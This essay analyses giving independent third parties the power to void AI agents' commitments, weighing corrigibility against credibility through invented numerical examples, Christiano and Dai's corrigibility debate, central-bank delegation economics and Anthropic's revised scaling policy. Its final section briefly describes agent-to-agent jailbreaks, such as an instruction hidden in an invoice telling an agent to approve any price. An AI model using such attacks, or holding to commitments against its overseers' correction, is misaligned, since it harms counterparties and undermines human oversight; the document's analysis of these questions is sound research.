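# Giving independent third parties the power to void an AI agent's commitments

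## What is override power over an AI agent's commitment, and why does its holder matter?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. Some of those tasks involve making promises to others, such as to deliver something, pay, hold a price or delete data. Override power is the authority to void such a promise so that it no longer binds the agent. The developer, the company that trains or runs the agent, ordinarily has this power because it controls the software. A promise is worth little to the recipient if the other side can cancel it at will, but if nobody can cancel it, it stands even when the agent has made a bad mistake. A middle course is to give the override to a neutral outsider, such as an arbitrator, an escrow agent, a trustee or an independent board. Nobody appears to run such an arrangement for AI agents yet, and the case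 for it rests on theory and on analogies with older institutions that also had trouble making believable promises.

### A promise of computing capacity

Suppose a developer's agent sells time on the developer's own processors. In June it promises an engineering firm a block of capacity for July at £1 million, payable on delivery. The firm has to spend £200,000 now, on staff and on preparing its data, and that money buys nothing if the capacity never arrives. If the capacity does arrive, the firm's work will bring in £1.3 million and leave it £100,000 ahead. (The figures are invented.)

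The agent has made a commitment to the firm, which is called the counterparty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines making a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or costly. The commitment is credible if the firm believes that the agent will follow through. Even an agent with no way out of its promise may fail to convince a firm that cannot check this.

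The firm should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of delivery is above L/(L+G), where L is what it loses if the promise is not kept and G is what it gains if the promise is kept. Here that threshold is 200,000/300,000, or two-thirds. A firm that had to spend £900,000 up front for the same profit would need to be 90% sure.

Now suppose the developer can cancel. In June the processors would fetch only £800,000 elsewhere, but there is a 40% chance that by July someone will offer £1.15 million, in which case the developer does better by dropping the firm. This is time inconsistency, where a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep once the other side has relied on it. The firm anticipates this and declines, because it would lose £20,000 on average (0.6 × £100,000 − 0.4 × £200,000). The developer then earns an average of £940,000 elsewhere in July, when a promise it could not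 break would have earned it £1 million. The power to cancel therefore costs the developer £60,000 on average, even though it never cancels anything.

The developer should not simply give up the freedom to override the agent's commitments, because the agent may have sold the same processors twice or misread the request, or the firm may turn out to be preparing a cyberattack. Developers want agents to be corrigible, meaning disposed to let their overseers stop, correct or change them. An agent that will keep a promise whatever its overseers say is no longer corrigible on that matter.

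### Four places to put the override

If the developer holds the override, it can easily correct the agent, but trust in the agent's commitments depends on the developer's incentives. Those incentives are sometimes enough. For example, a large seller of computing capacity that would lose years of business by cheating one client can make modest promises on its reputation alone. Reputation helps less when the agent is new. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents start with little trust by default because whoever deploys them can run them remotely and create or destroy them easily. They also expect extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high, which is when the counterparty most needs the promise to hold.

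If nobody holds override power, the firm has only technical failure to worry about and will almost certainly go ahead. The double sale and the cyberattack also go ahead. The developer may still have residual control, meaning that it can in fact switch the agent off or retrain it, regardless of the agreement. Whether it can keep the power to shut the agent down while giving up the power to void its commitments is a separate question. But using residual control to escape one bad promise is a crude remedy, and a counterparty that expects the developer to do this must once again trust the developer.

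The counterparty could hold the override instead, much like an ordinary creditor, who can let a debtor off. The firm can then trust the promise as much as if nobody held the power, because the promise ends only when the firm chooses. The developer gets very little from this arrangement. If the agent mistakenly quoted £100,000 instead of £1 million, the firm has a strong incentive to hold it to the lower price, or to sell the release for most of the difference. A firm planning a cyberattack will never release the agent.

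The remaining option is a third-party holder, which may void the commitment only under conditions the parties fix in advance, called triggers. A double sale or good evidence of criminal use might be a trigger, but a better offer from someone else would not. If the firm puts the chance of a trigger at 5%, its expected gain is 0.95 × £100,000 minus 0.05 × £200,000, or £85,000, and it goes ahead. The developer can again have mistakes corrected in the listed cases, though more slowly than if it could act alone, but not mistakes that nobody thought to list.

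The 5% estimate is only as reliable as the holder, so the firm also has to ask whether the holder might void the promise as a favour to the developer that pays its fees. A holder is captured when it comes to serve one side while remaining formally neutral. This risk is why legal independence, which the rules confer, should be distinguished from actual independence, which shows in the holder's conduct. In the example, the combined chance of voiding through triggers, errors and favours can reach one in three before the firm refuses the deal. If the firm had to put up £900,000 up front, the limit would be one in ten. The alignment writers Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have discussed whether a third-party holder removes the firm's problem or only moves it. The example suggests that the answer depends partly on how much the counterparty has to risk.

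### Why an unbreakable promise is dangerous

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Its benefit is that it lets parties cooperate where trust is essential but hard to establish, as in treaties, economic policy and contracts. AI agents might be better than people at making such commitments. For example, an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information after using it, which no human can do at will.

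The same ability makes threats credible. A ransomware attacker earns more if victims believe that paying will bring their data back. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if attackers can make credible threats tied to complicated demands. Others can also exploit a party that has committed itself to something generous and rigid.

An AI agent could also carry out a commitment by mistake. If a nuclear submarine's deterrent were automated, a false alarm in its warning system could lead to a launch with no human in the loop to stop it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, and once triggered it left little chance to call off the launch. Commitments by a few agents could also trigger others across a network, or conflict with commitments that other actors have made.

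Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to hand decisions to AI agents. If that is right without qualification, every gain in safety from human oversight reduces trust by an equal amount, and there is no middle course.

I̶t̶ ̶

is an argument and not a finding, though, and it treats all intervention alike. The engineering firm does not fear intervention as such. It fears intervention by the one party that gains from cancelling. A human with nothing to gain, acting on grounds the firm accepted beforehand, takes away much less of its confidence. This is the opening that a third-party holder tries to use. It works for promises that both sides want to be believable. An extortionist has no reason to sign up to an outside body that might cancel the threat.

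A holder may also fail to use its override well. If it never disagrees with the agent, it gives the developer no correction. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

### Earlier proposals for a third party

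The idea of bringing in an outsider predates today's AI agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists four kinds of commitment device that rest on some social infrastructure: reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware. Delegation there means that agents hand decision-making power to "a trusted third party or a central authority".

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates why an agent would make a binding commitment. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other prefers to cooperate too. Better information would not have this effect, because the players already know everything relevant. A mediator that plays for both sides could provide the conditional commitment.

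A mediator of this kind is a precursor of the third-party override, but the agent gives up more control to it, because it makes the decision itself. An override holder lets the agent make its own deals and decides only whether one of them may end early.

The forum post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes another role for the outsider, as a central arbitrator that checks whether an AI system really intends to keep its word. The arbitrator would be far more capable than the systems it serves, and they would build it together so that each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The post notes that such an arbitrator might cost more than the trade it makes possible is worth, and that even a much more capable system might fail to read another's intentions. An override holder has an easier task, since it only needs to establish whether a trigger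 has occurred.

### A promiser that judges its own promise

The worry about the developer assumes that companies sometimes change their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. A recent case suggests that they do, although it concerns a company's pledge to the public and not an AI agent's promise to a counterparty. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge.

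The company's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

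These reasons are serious, and the company gave them openly, before the situation it feared had arisen. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept them. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a pledge it will not follow, and they had already thought a pause unlikely.

Their account of the old pledge is more troubling for anyone relying on a promise. The pledge always had an escape clause, which in the first version covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly as to threaten imminent catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover cases where another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also report that the company gave a perverse incentive as a reason for the change.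 Declaring a threshold crossed would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The same company made the promise, wrote the exceptions, and judged whether the conditions had been met.

The replacement has the same structure. Anthropic now commits to delay development where needed if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. By July 2026, Anthropic had also stated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

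Reading this as plain self-interest would be unfair. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and its chief executive acknowledged "costly delays". But the company chose that pause at the time, so nobody outside could have counted on it in February or spent money relying on it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a promiser has revised its promise out of an honest change of mind or for convenience, and a counterparty in the engineering firm's position would have to allow for both.

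### Voiding, breach, renegotiation and expiry

Suppose July passes and the engineering firm gets no processors. If the promise ran only to 31 July and the firm never asked for its capacity, the commitment expired under its own terms, without anyone deciding to end it. If the firm took £50,000 to wait until September, the two sides renegotiated, and the firm's consent released the agent from the old date. If the developer sold the processors to a higher bidder, it breached the commitment, which still binds, and the firm can claim whatever penalty or compensation the deal provides. Voiding doesn't need the firm's consent at the time. If the holder stays within its triggers, voiding breaks no promise, because both sides accepted the holder's authority when they made the deal. It also ends the commitment, so neither side can breach it afterwards.

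A developer that holds its own override can turn the third of these cases into the fourth by announcing it. The dispute over Anthropic's pledge is more or less about this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who followed the change closely think the company broke its commitments, while the company describes its policy as a "living document" that it amended by its own procedure. Both descriptions fit because Anthropic had kept the power to decide which one applied.

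With some commitments, the developer cannot choose to breach and pay compensation. If software transfers the processors automatically on 1 July and the firm will not agree to new terms, the only ways to stop a mistaken transfer are to use the override or shut the system down.

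## Does giving the override to a third party solve the credibility problem or move it?

Paul Christiano's post "Corrigibility", first published in June 2017, describes an AI agent that switches off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to. Such an agent would presumably drop a promise for the same reason. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether corrigibility therefore rules out a hoped-for benefit of AI, that AI systems might cooperate better than people do because they can be more transparent to each other. If humans can override any binding commitment an AI makes, other AIs cannot trust it more than they trust its operator.

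Christiano replied by imagining a "treaty AI", a system that enforces an agreement between two agents. Neither agent could have the power to correct it, which he said was a big reason such a system seems scary. He often imagines it answering to a judiciary instead. The judiciary would only need to correct the treaty AI, so it could work even if it were too slow and expensive to enforce the agreement itself. But he conceded that someone has to construct the judiciary, which raises the same questions.

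He also argued that making binding agreements and delegating to an AI are separate problems. If people have any way of binding themselves, a person can commit first and then hand the work to an AI that obeys them. For example, the developer selling processor time could sign a contract with the engineering firm and put down a large deposit that it forfeits if it cancels. Its agent could stay fully corrigible, because the developer would no longer want to order a cancellation.

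Christiano's separation works only where the human can make credible commitments. A court can make the developer pay for missing processors, but it can do much less about a broken promise to erase private data, because no payment makes the data secret again. Courts are also little help when an agent makes thousands of small deals a day with strangers abroad, because suing costs more than a deal is worth. And the separation gives up the benefit Dai was asking about, since the AI's commitments are never more credible than its operator's. To get that benefit back, some part of the system has to be outside the operator's control, and someone else has to decide when to correct it. So the separation is logically sound, but we still need to ask whether a third party can be trusted with the override.

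One suggestion in a later forum discussion was to let an AI make uncorrectable commitments only if they last no longer than a purchase. That is sensible for a payment that clears in a second, but it doesn't help the engineering firm, which spends its money in June and waits until July.

### How often can the holder give way?

Suppose the firm has to spend £80,000, and receives £100,000 if the promise is kept and nothing if it is voided. It breaks even when the chance of voiding is 20%, so it will deal only if the chance is no higher than that. Suppose also that a real emergency, which everyone agrees should void the promise, arises 5% of the time. In a separate 70% of cases there is no emergency, but the developer would profit from voiding. (These figures are invented too.)

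If the developer holds the override, the chance of voiding is 75% and the firm would lose £55,000 on average. If a third party holds it instead, voiding in every real emergency and yielding to the developer in a share k of the profitable cases, the chance of voiding is 0.05 + 0.70k. This is at most 0.20 only if k is at most 0.15/0.70, or about 21%.

So the holder doesn't have to be incorruptible. The firm still goes ahead if the holder gives way in one profitable case out of five, but refuses at one in four. If the firm had to spend £90,000 for the same £100,000, k could be no more than about 7%, and at £95,000 it would have to be zero. If real emergencies were themselves more common than 20%, the firm would refuse the original deal even with a perfectly honest holder.

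This suggests that "solve or move" is a slightly misleading choice, because a third party can move the problem and still help the firm a great deal, provided the developer finds it much harder to get its way with the third party. The size of k depends on what the developer would gain and the holder would lose if the holder yielded, and on how much of either the firm can observe. Economists have studied these questions for decades, mostly in settings unrelated to AI.

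### Committing through someone else

The idea of binding oneself through a delegate goes back to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* summarises it, a player who sends an agent with irreversible instructions to follow some strategy has committed to that strategy. For example, a salesperson with no authority to lower the price can refuse a discount more convincingly than the shop's owner can. The owner benefits from giving up the power to concede, but only if the owner cannot change the instructions and the customer knows it.

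In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Fershtman, Judd and Kalai model a game in which each player hires a delegate to play on its behalf. The contracts between players and delegates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. They show that every Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between the delegates. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player would carry out its part of the plan if the moment came, which is close to what the engineering firm wants from a promise.

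The result assumes that everyone sees the contracts and that nobody can change them afterwards. For an override holder, this would mean publishing its mandate (the written terms on which it acts), including how it is paid and what it loses if it voids a commitment without a trigger. The firm could then work out for itself what the holder would do.

The developer might publish one mandate and privately agree to another, so that the firm can't see the real terms. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) finds that a contract outsiders can't observe doesn't commit anyone, in the sense that it doesn't change which equilibria are possible, if two things are common knowledge: that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the agent has the same preferences over income and effort as its employer. The other side then has no reason to think that the contract departs from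 what the employer wants.

Katz thought those conditions would typically fail, but an exception seems useful here. Employers write some terms only to motivate an agent or share risk with it, and those terms can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, suppose an arbitration body pays all its arbitrators a flat salary and dismisses those whose rulings are often overturned. It adopted these rules to get careful work from its staff, not to please the engineering firm. But the firm can reasonably infer from them that an arbitrator has little to gain by favouring the developer, even without seeing the contract for its own case.

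Later work makes secrecy look slightly less damaging. According to *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009), a hidden contract can support a commitment in games where the players move in turn, as long as nobody can renegotiate it. But the outcome without commitment remains an equilibrium too. Which one occurs depends on what the other side believes, and that is a poor basis for spending £80,000.

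### When the holder and the developer can rewrite the mandate

Renegotiation is a more serious problem than secrecy. Gerratana and Koçkesen illustrate it with a bargaining game. A proposer makes either a generous offer or a stingy one, and a responder accepts or refuses. The responder gets 3 from accepting the generous offer, 1 from accepting the stingy one, and nothing from refusing the stingy one. The responder would like to threaten to refuse a stingy offer, but the proposer knows it would accept, because 1 is better than nothing. The proposer therefore makes the stingy offer.

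The responder can make its threat to refuse a stingy offer credible by signing a contract with a neutral outsider. It pays the outsider a small fee and agrees to pay a further penalty of more than 1 if it accepts a stingy offer. The responder then does better by refusing such an offer than by accepting it. If the proposer can see the contract, it makes the generous offer and the responder never pays the penalty.

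If the responder and the outsider can cancel the contract whenever both agree, it won't deter a stingy offer. Enforcing the contract after such an offer would mean refusing it and getting nothing. Both gain if they drop the penalty, because the responder can then accept the offer and they can share 1 between them. The proposer foresees this and has no reason to offer more.

This reasoning applies whenever renegotiation is frictionless. A commitment works by making someone act against their interests at some point in the game, and if play reaches that point, the two parties to the contract can gain by rewriting it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts don't usually interfere when both parties agree to replace an old contract with a new one. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts such contracts with a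 commitment made by investing in physical capital, which a firm can't undo by signing a new document.

But private information can make renegotiation fail. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract is meant to commit the firm to producing so much after entry that the competitor would rather stay away. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract is useless, because they will agree to cut production once the competitor enters. If one of them knows something the other doesn't, they may be unable to agree on the cut, and the commitment can survive.

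Gerratana and Koçkesen get a similar effect in the bargaining game by hiding the proposer's offer from the outsider. The contract now charges the responder a fee for accepting any offer and 1 less for refusing. A responder facing a stingy offer is as well off refusing as accepting, so it can carry out its threat to refuse. If the responder asks for new terms instead, the outsider can't tell whether the offer was stingy. If the outsider believes the offer was generous, it expects to collect the full fee under the old contract and turns down anything less. Hiding information from the outsider doesn't preserve commitments in every game. It fails in a sequential version of the "battle of the sexes", another simple game.

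A holder's ignorance might protect the engineering firm to some extent, because a holder that can't tell a real emergency from a better offer has reason to be suspicious whenever the developer asks it to loosen the mandate. But it will also be slower to recognise a real emergency, and emergencies are the reason for having an override.

The counterparty firm has a better protection that these models leave out. In all of them, the party to be impressed is outside the contract. Dewatripont's firm and its workers, for example, can change their agreement without asking the competitor, because the competitor didn't sign it. An override arrangement could include the counterparty firm as a party to the holder's mandate, so that nobody could validly change the mandate without that firm's consent.

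The timing of renegotiation also matters. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds, in an example with two competing firms, that contracts keep their strategic value if renegotiation happens before the contracts become common knowledge at the start of the game. The developer and the holder can redraft the mandate as often as they like in May, but the firm needs the terms to stay fixed from the day in June when it spends its money.

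### Whoever appoints can dismiss

Even a fixed and public mandate adds little credibility if the developer can replace whoever holds the override. Monetary economists have debated a similar problem. A government would like people to expect low inflation so that they accept modest wages. It would then like to create more inflation than they expected, because that temporarily raises output. People see this coming and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. One proposed remedy was to hand monetary policy to a central banker under a contract with a penalty that rises with inflation.

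Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that the government and the central bank share the temptation to create surprise inflation. Because the government can decline to enforce the penalty, contracts that penalize a central bank for inflation "merely relocate" the problem. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, agree that the remedy assumes people already believe the government, and suggest that this may be why real examples are hard to find. Similarly, a developer that can replace the third party holding the override with a more compliant one has, in effect, kept the override.

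Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, turned the objection into a model. The government announces a penalty for the central banker, people form their expectations, and the government then decides what penalty to apply in fact. Departing from the announcement has a cost, which economists call a reappointment cost, and which grows with the square of the departure. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a reply that shares Jensen's main title, sets out the algebra. If inflation without delegation would be B, then inflation with delegation is

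B / (1 + φΛ²)

where φ is the weight that the government puts on reappointment costs. Λ equals 1 + λα², where α is the boost to output from each point of surprise inflation and λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation.

If φ is 1 and Λ is 2, the government applies only two-thirds of the penalty that it announced. People expect this, but the remaining penalty still cuts inflation to a fifth of what it would have been. Inflation reaches zero only if φ is infinite, meaning that the government cares only about reappointment costs.

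In Jensen's repeated game, the government must be more patient to keep inflation at zero with delegation than without it. People trust the government until it surprises them, and then expect the worse outcome for one period. Without delegation, fear of this is enough to keep inflation at zero if the government gives next period's losses at least 1/Λ of the weight of this period's, which is one-half in the example. With delegation, the required weight is (1 + φΛ²)/(Λ(1 + φΛ)), or five-sixths. It is higher because delegation softens the punishment. If people lose trust, inflation rises to only a fifth of the level it would reach without delegation. Delegation also reduces what the government can gain by a surprise, but by less.

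Something similar could happen with AI agents. A large seller that already keeps its promises to protect its reputation might appoint a holder that is fairly hard to dismiss. Some clients might then stay after a cancellation because they think the holder will prevent most other cancellations, which would give the seller less reason to be careful. So a holder that is only fairly hard to dismiss may add little for a seller with a strong reputation, and could even do harm.

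But Jensen asks whether delegation can make the best possible policy fully credible, while the engineering firm only needs the chance of voiding to be below 20%. In the one-off version of his model, delegation cuts inflation by four-fifths, and a comparable cut in favours to the developer would bring k down from 100% to 20%, just inside the firm's limit. Inflation and favours are different quantities, so this only shows how different the two standards are. An agent that is new to its market, with no reputation for a holder to weaken, looks more like the one-off case.

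### Slow, public and costly dismissal

Defenders of delegation reply that dismissing someone is harder than changing one's mind. Rotondi quotes Alberto Alesina's remark that it is institutionally harder to dismiss a conservative central banker than to go back on a policy announcement. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued that the institution has to be hard to change only "within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts", such as wage agreements already signed.

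The reply's point about time seems to be its most useful one for AI agents. The holder needs to be safe from dismissal only until the last promise it oversees has been performed. If the engineering firm's processors are due on 1 July and the developer has to give the holder six months' notice, a decision in June to dismiss it would take effect only after the due date. Most deals between software agents would probably last less than six months. A promise to keep data deleted for ten years is much more exposed, because ten years leaves plenty of time to change the holder, its rules and its staff.

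Replacing the holder also costs the developer money, and the firm can compare that cost with what the developer would gain from voiding. Take the deal with £80,000 at risk, and suppose that when voiding is profitable, the developer's gain is equally likely to be anything between zero and £50,000. If replacing the holder costs £25,000 in penalties and lost business, the developer gains by doing it in half of those cases. The chance of voiding is then 40%, and the firm refuses the deal. If the cost is £40,000, the developer gains in only a fifth of those cases, the chance of voiding is 19%, and the firm goes ahead. The cost has to be high, but it can be lower than the developer's largest possible gain.

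Rotondi reaches a similar conclusion about central banks by a different route. Jensen considered only the government's reputation, but Rotondi lets the central banker build one too, by announcing an inflation target that people will expect it to meet whatever the government does. Reappointment costs can then be fairly high without being prohibitive. In *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi go further and argue that delegation does more than move the credibility problem, because it allows zero inflation in economies where impatience would otherwise make it unsustainable. If they are right, a developer should look for a third party that has its own reputation to protect. An arbitration body that serves hundreds of companies has more to lose from one corrupt ruling than a panel set up for a single developer.

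Publicity helps too, though the economists disagree about how much credit delegation deserves. Al-Nowaihi and Levine accept that a central banker's contract doesn't solve time inconsistency by itself, because sometimes everyone party to it would gain from changing it. They argue that its strength is that people can see the change, which can damage the government's reputation. According to Rotondi, Jensen replies that this assumes away secrecy, and that the improvement comes from making changes visible rather than from delegation. That seems right, but a designer can use both delegation and visible changes. A public register of override holders, with every replacement announced before it takes effect, would be easier for the firm to follow than a developer's private deliberations about whether to cancel.

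Mihov and Sibert give another reason why the credibility problem may be easier to handle once it moves to a third party. A government that can't commit to a policy may still be able to commit to a constitutional or nearly constitutional arrangement, such as an independent central bank. They favour a committee that the government sets up once and then leaves alone, because a government with no right to intervene can't use punishing a deviation as an excuse to intervene improperly. For the same reason, they are wary of escape clauses, including Susanne Lohmann's proposal to let a government override its central bank at a cost. By the same logic, a developer that keeps the right to dismiss the override holder for misconduct will be tempted to allege misconduct when it dislikes the holder's decisions.

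McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, still defends central bank independence. He argues that looser money raises output and employment within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker will inflate too much. A central bank shielded from daily political pressure can take the longer view. This argument holds even if the government can eventually overrule the bank. To meet a July target, a developer's sales team might cancel a promise even when doing so hurts the developer over three years. An outside holder of the override with no such target could protect both the developer and the firm from this short-sightedness.

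None of this shows that appointing bodies actually hesitate to dismiss the people they appoint. Finding out whether they do would require examining the historical record of central banks.

### Side deals

A developer that can buy the override holder's cooperation doesn't need to dismiss it. Rotondi reports Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff's objection that a government can always offer its central banker new rewards, openly or secretly, to offset the penalty on inflation. If a developer did the same, the published mandate and the holder would both stay in place, and the firm would see only a ruling that an emergency had occurred.

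Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion in organisations is the standard treatment of this problem. A principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent, and the agent can bribe the supervisor to keep quiet about its findings. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent would pay to suppress it, or by reducing what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence.

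In the engineering firm's case, if voiding is worth £50,000 to the developer, the holder must expect to lose at least £50,000 by giving way. If the side deal has a one-in-four chance of coming to light, the holder must lose £200,000 when it does, which is 100 times its fee if it earns £2,000 a case. A large arbitration body might have that much future business to lose. But if most of that business comes from the same developer, the prospect of future fees also gives the holder a reason to please the developer, even without a bribe.

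The firm could in principle outbid the developer. Once it has spent its £80,000, it stands to lose £100,000 of revenue if the holder voids the promise, which is more than the developer would gain. But a holder that takes bids can charge the firm for not voiding the promise. If the firm expects this charge to exceed its £20,000 profit, it will not enter the deal.

Tirole's model suggests a cheaper safeguard, because his supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose the override holder can't forge evidence either, and may void a commitment only by producing evidence of a trigger that others can check, such as two contracts in which the agent sold the same processors. The developer then can't pay the holder to invent an emergency. But a firm planning a cyberattack could still pay the holder to overlook real evidence, and the commitment would stand when it should have ended. A strict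 evidence rule therefore protects the counterparty's money better than it protects the public. It also works badly for emergencies that are hard to document in time.

### Who watches the holder?

This again requires Christiano's judiciary, since someone has to check the evidence and punish a holder that lies. Galle and Huq (2025) discuss a related question about government borrowing. In 1935, eight members of the US Supreme Court agreed that Congress must be able to promise its creditors not to undermine the value of its debts. Galle and Huq doubt that judges can make such promises credible by enforcing them, and think independent central banks are the most promising solution available. But they also want courts to review important monetary decisions under ordinary administrative law, which they expect would probably make the banks more independent.

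That arrangement doesn't require the court to be able to run monetary policy or the bank to be beyond suspicion. An override holder could similarly have a reviewer. Suppose that the holder would yield to the developer in 40% of the profitable cases, well above the firm's 21% limit, and that a voiding takes effect only if a separate reviewer agrees. If the reviewer would also yield 40% of the time, independently of the holder, both would yield in only 16% of those cases, which is within the limit.

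The calculation fails if the same developer pays both the override holder and the reviewer, or if the reviewer simply trusts the holder's account of what happened. In the worst case, the two always yield together, and the chance that both yield is still 40%. Adding a second body also makes it harder to void a promise that ought to end. If each body independently misses one real emergency in ten, the promise stays in force in 19% of emergencies.

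## When should the third party void a commitment, and who should pay?

Nobody can catch an override holder exceeding its mandate unless the mandate is clear. Suppose the developer and the engineering firm agree that the holder may void their deal if the agent has sold the same processors twice. A reviewer can check this by comparing two contracts. If the holder may void the deal when it poses "a serious risk to the public", the reviewer has to judge the risk. If the holder may void the deal whenever it thinks best, the reviewer can check only whether the holder was honest.

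### Fixed triggers, standards and open discretion

Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, distinguish goal independence, the freedom to set the final aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue them. A bank that must hit a given growth rate of the money stock has neither. New Zealand's Reserve Bank had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government described its goals precisely. Similarly, a third party that applies a fixed trigger has neither kind of independence, and one that applies a standard such as "serious risk to the public" has only instrument independence. One with open discretion has both, because it also decides what the power to void is for.

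The engineering firm that spends £80,000 to earn £100,000 will accept at most a 20% chance that the deal will be voided. As before, a real emergency arises in 5% of deals, and in another 70% there is no emergency but the developer would profit from voiding. The table adds invented figures for how a holder might behave under each mandate.

| Mandate | Real emergencies in which the holder voids | Profitable cases in which it gives way | Chance of voiding | Firm's average gain |
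| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed triggers | 60% | 1% | 3.7% | £16,300 |
| Standard | 90% | 10% | 11.5% | £8,500 |
| Open discretion | 98% | 30% | 25.9% | −£5,900 |

The firm refuses the deal under open discretion, so the holder never gets to use its ability to recognise nearly every emergency. The choice between fixed triggers and a standard is harder. The standard costs the firm £7,800 more per deal and catches 1.5 more emergencies in every hundred deals, or about £520,000 for each extra emergency caught. That is a low price if the emergency is a cyberattack on a hospital, but far too high if it is a mispriced order.

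A single probability of voiding is a crude measure of a holder's trustworthiness, but economists have found this kind of measure workable. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) measure a central bank's lack of credibility by a constant, publicly known probability that it will renege on its plans.

A longer list of fixed triggers would probably still miss some situations. King (2004) argues in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* that nobody can describe all possible future states of the world, so a complete contract would be undesirable even if someone could enforce it. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, likewise assume that governments can commit only to simple rules, for the same reasons that private contracts list only some contingencies. They compare a zero-inflation rule with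 a policymaker who responds to each economic shock but also gives in to the temptation to inflate.

With the values in their numerical example, the equations give an average loss of 2.0 under the rule and about 2.2 under discretion. Discretion still does better whenever the shock is larger than about 1.2 in either direction, which happens in roughly one year in five. A rule that responded correctly to every shock without inflating would reduce the average loss to about 1.7, but it may not be possible to write one.

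Haubrich and Ritter also point out that a government that doesn't commit today can still commit tomorrow, so waiting has value. In their example, the government should put off committing to the rule whenever the shock exceeds about 1.02, which happens about 30% of the time. For override arrangements, this favours fixing the triggers separately for each deal and revising the list for later deals, for example by adding a trigger to August's contracts if an unlisted emergency occurs in July.

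### Reversing a deal after a jailbreak

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest existing proposal for AI agents. It discusses "rollbacks", which are tools for voiding or undoing what an agent has done. In one example, two users let their agents make a financial transaction on the condition that it will be reversed if an independent, objective third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other. Jailbreaking an AI system means feeding it input that gets it to ignore its instructions or safeguards. The third party could be an automatic monitoring system.

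Voiding a commitment because an agent was jailbroken would sometimes require only a finding of fact. If one agent hides an instruction in an invoice telling the other to approve any price, few people would dispute that this is a jailbreak. But an agent might also invent a deadline, appeal to the other's sympathy or repeat a request two hundred times, and then the third party has to decide where hard bargaining ends and jailbreaking begins. The parties could avoid this by defining a jailbreak narrowly, for example as a message that pretends to come from the receiving agent's operator. This would make decisions more predictable, but attackers would switch to methods outside the definition.

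Reversal alone also doesn't deter attackers. Suppose a successful jailbreak is worth £50,000 and the monitor catches nine in ten. If voiding the deal is the only penalty, each attempt still earns £5,000 on average. A deposit of £6,000, forfeited on a finding of jailbreaking, would make the attempt unprofitable. A user whose agent has made a bad trade also has a reason to falsely allege a jailbreak. A charge for failed claims would discourage this, but also some honest claims.

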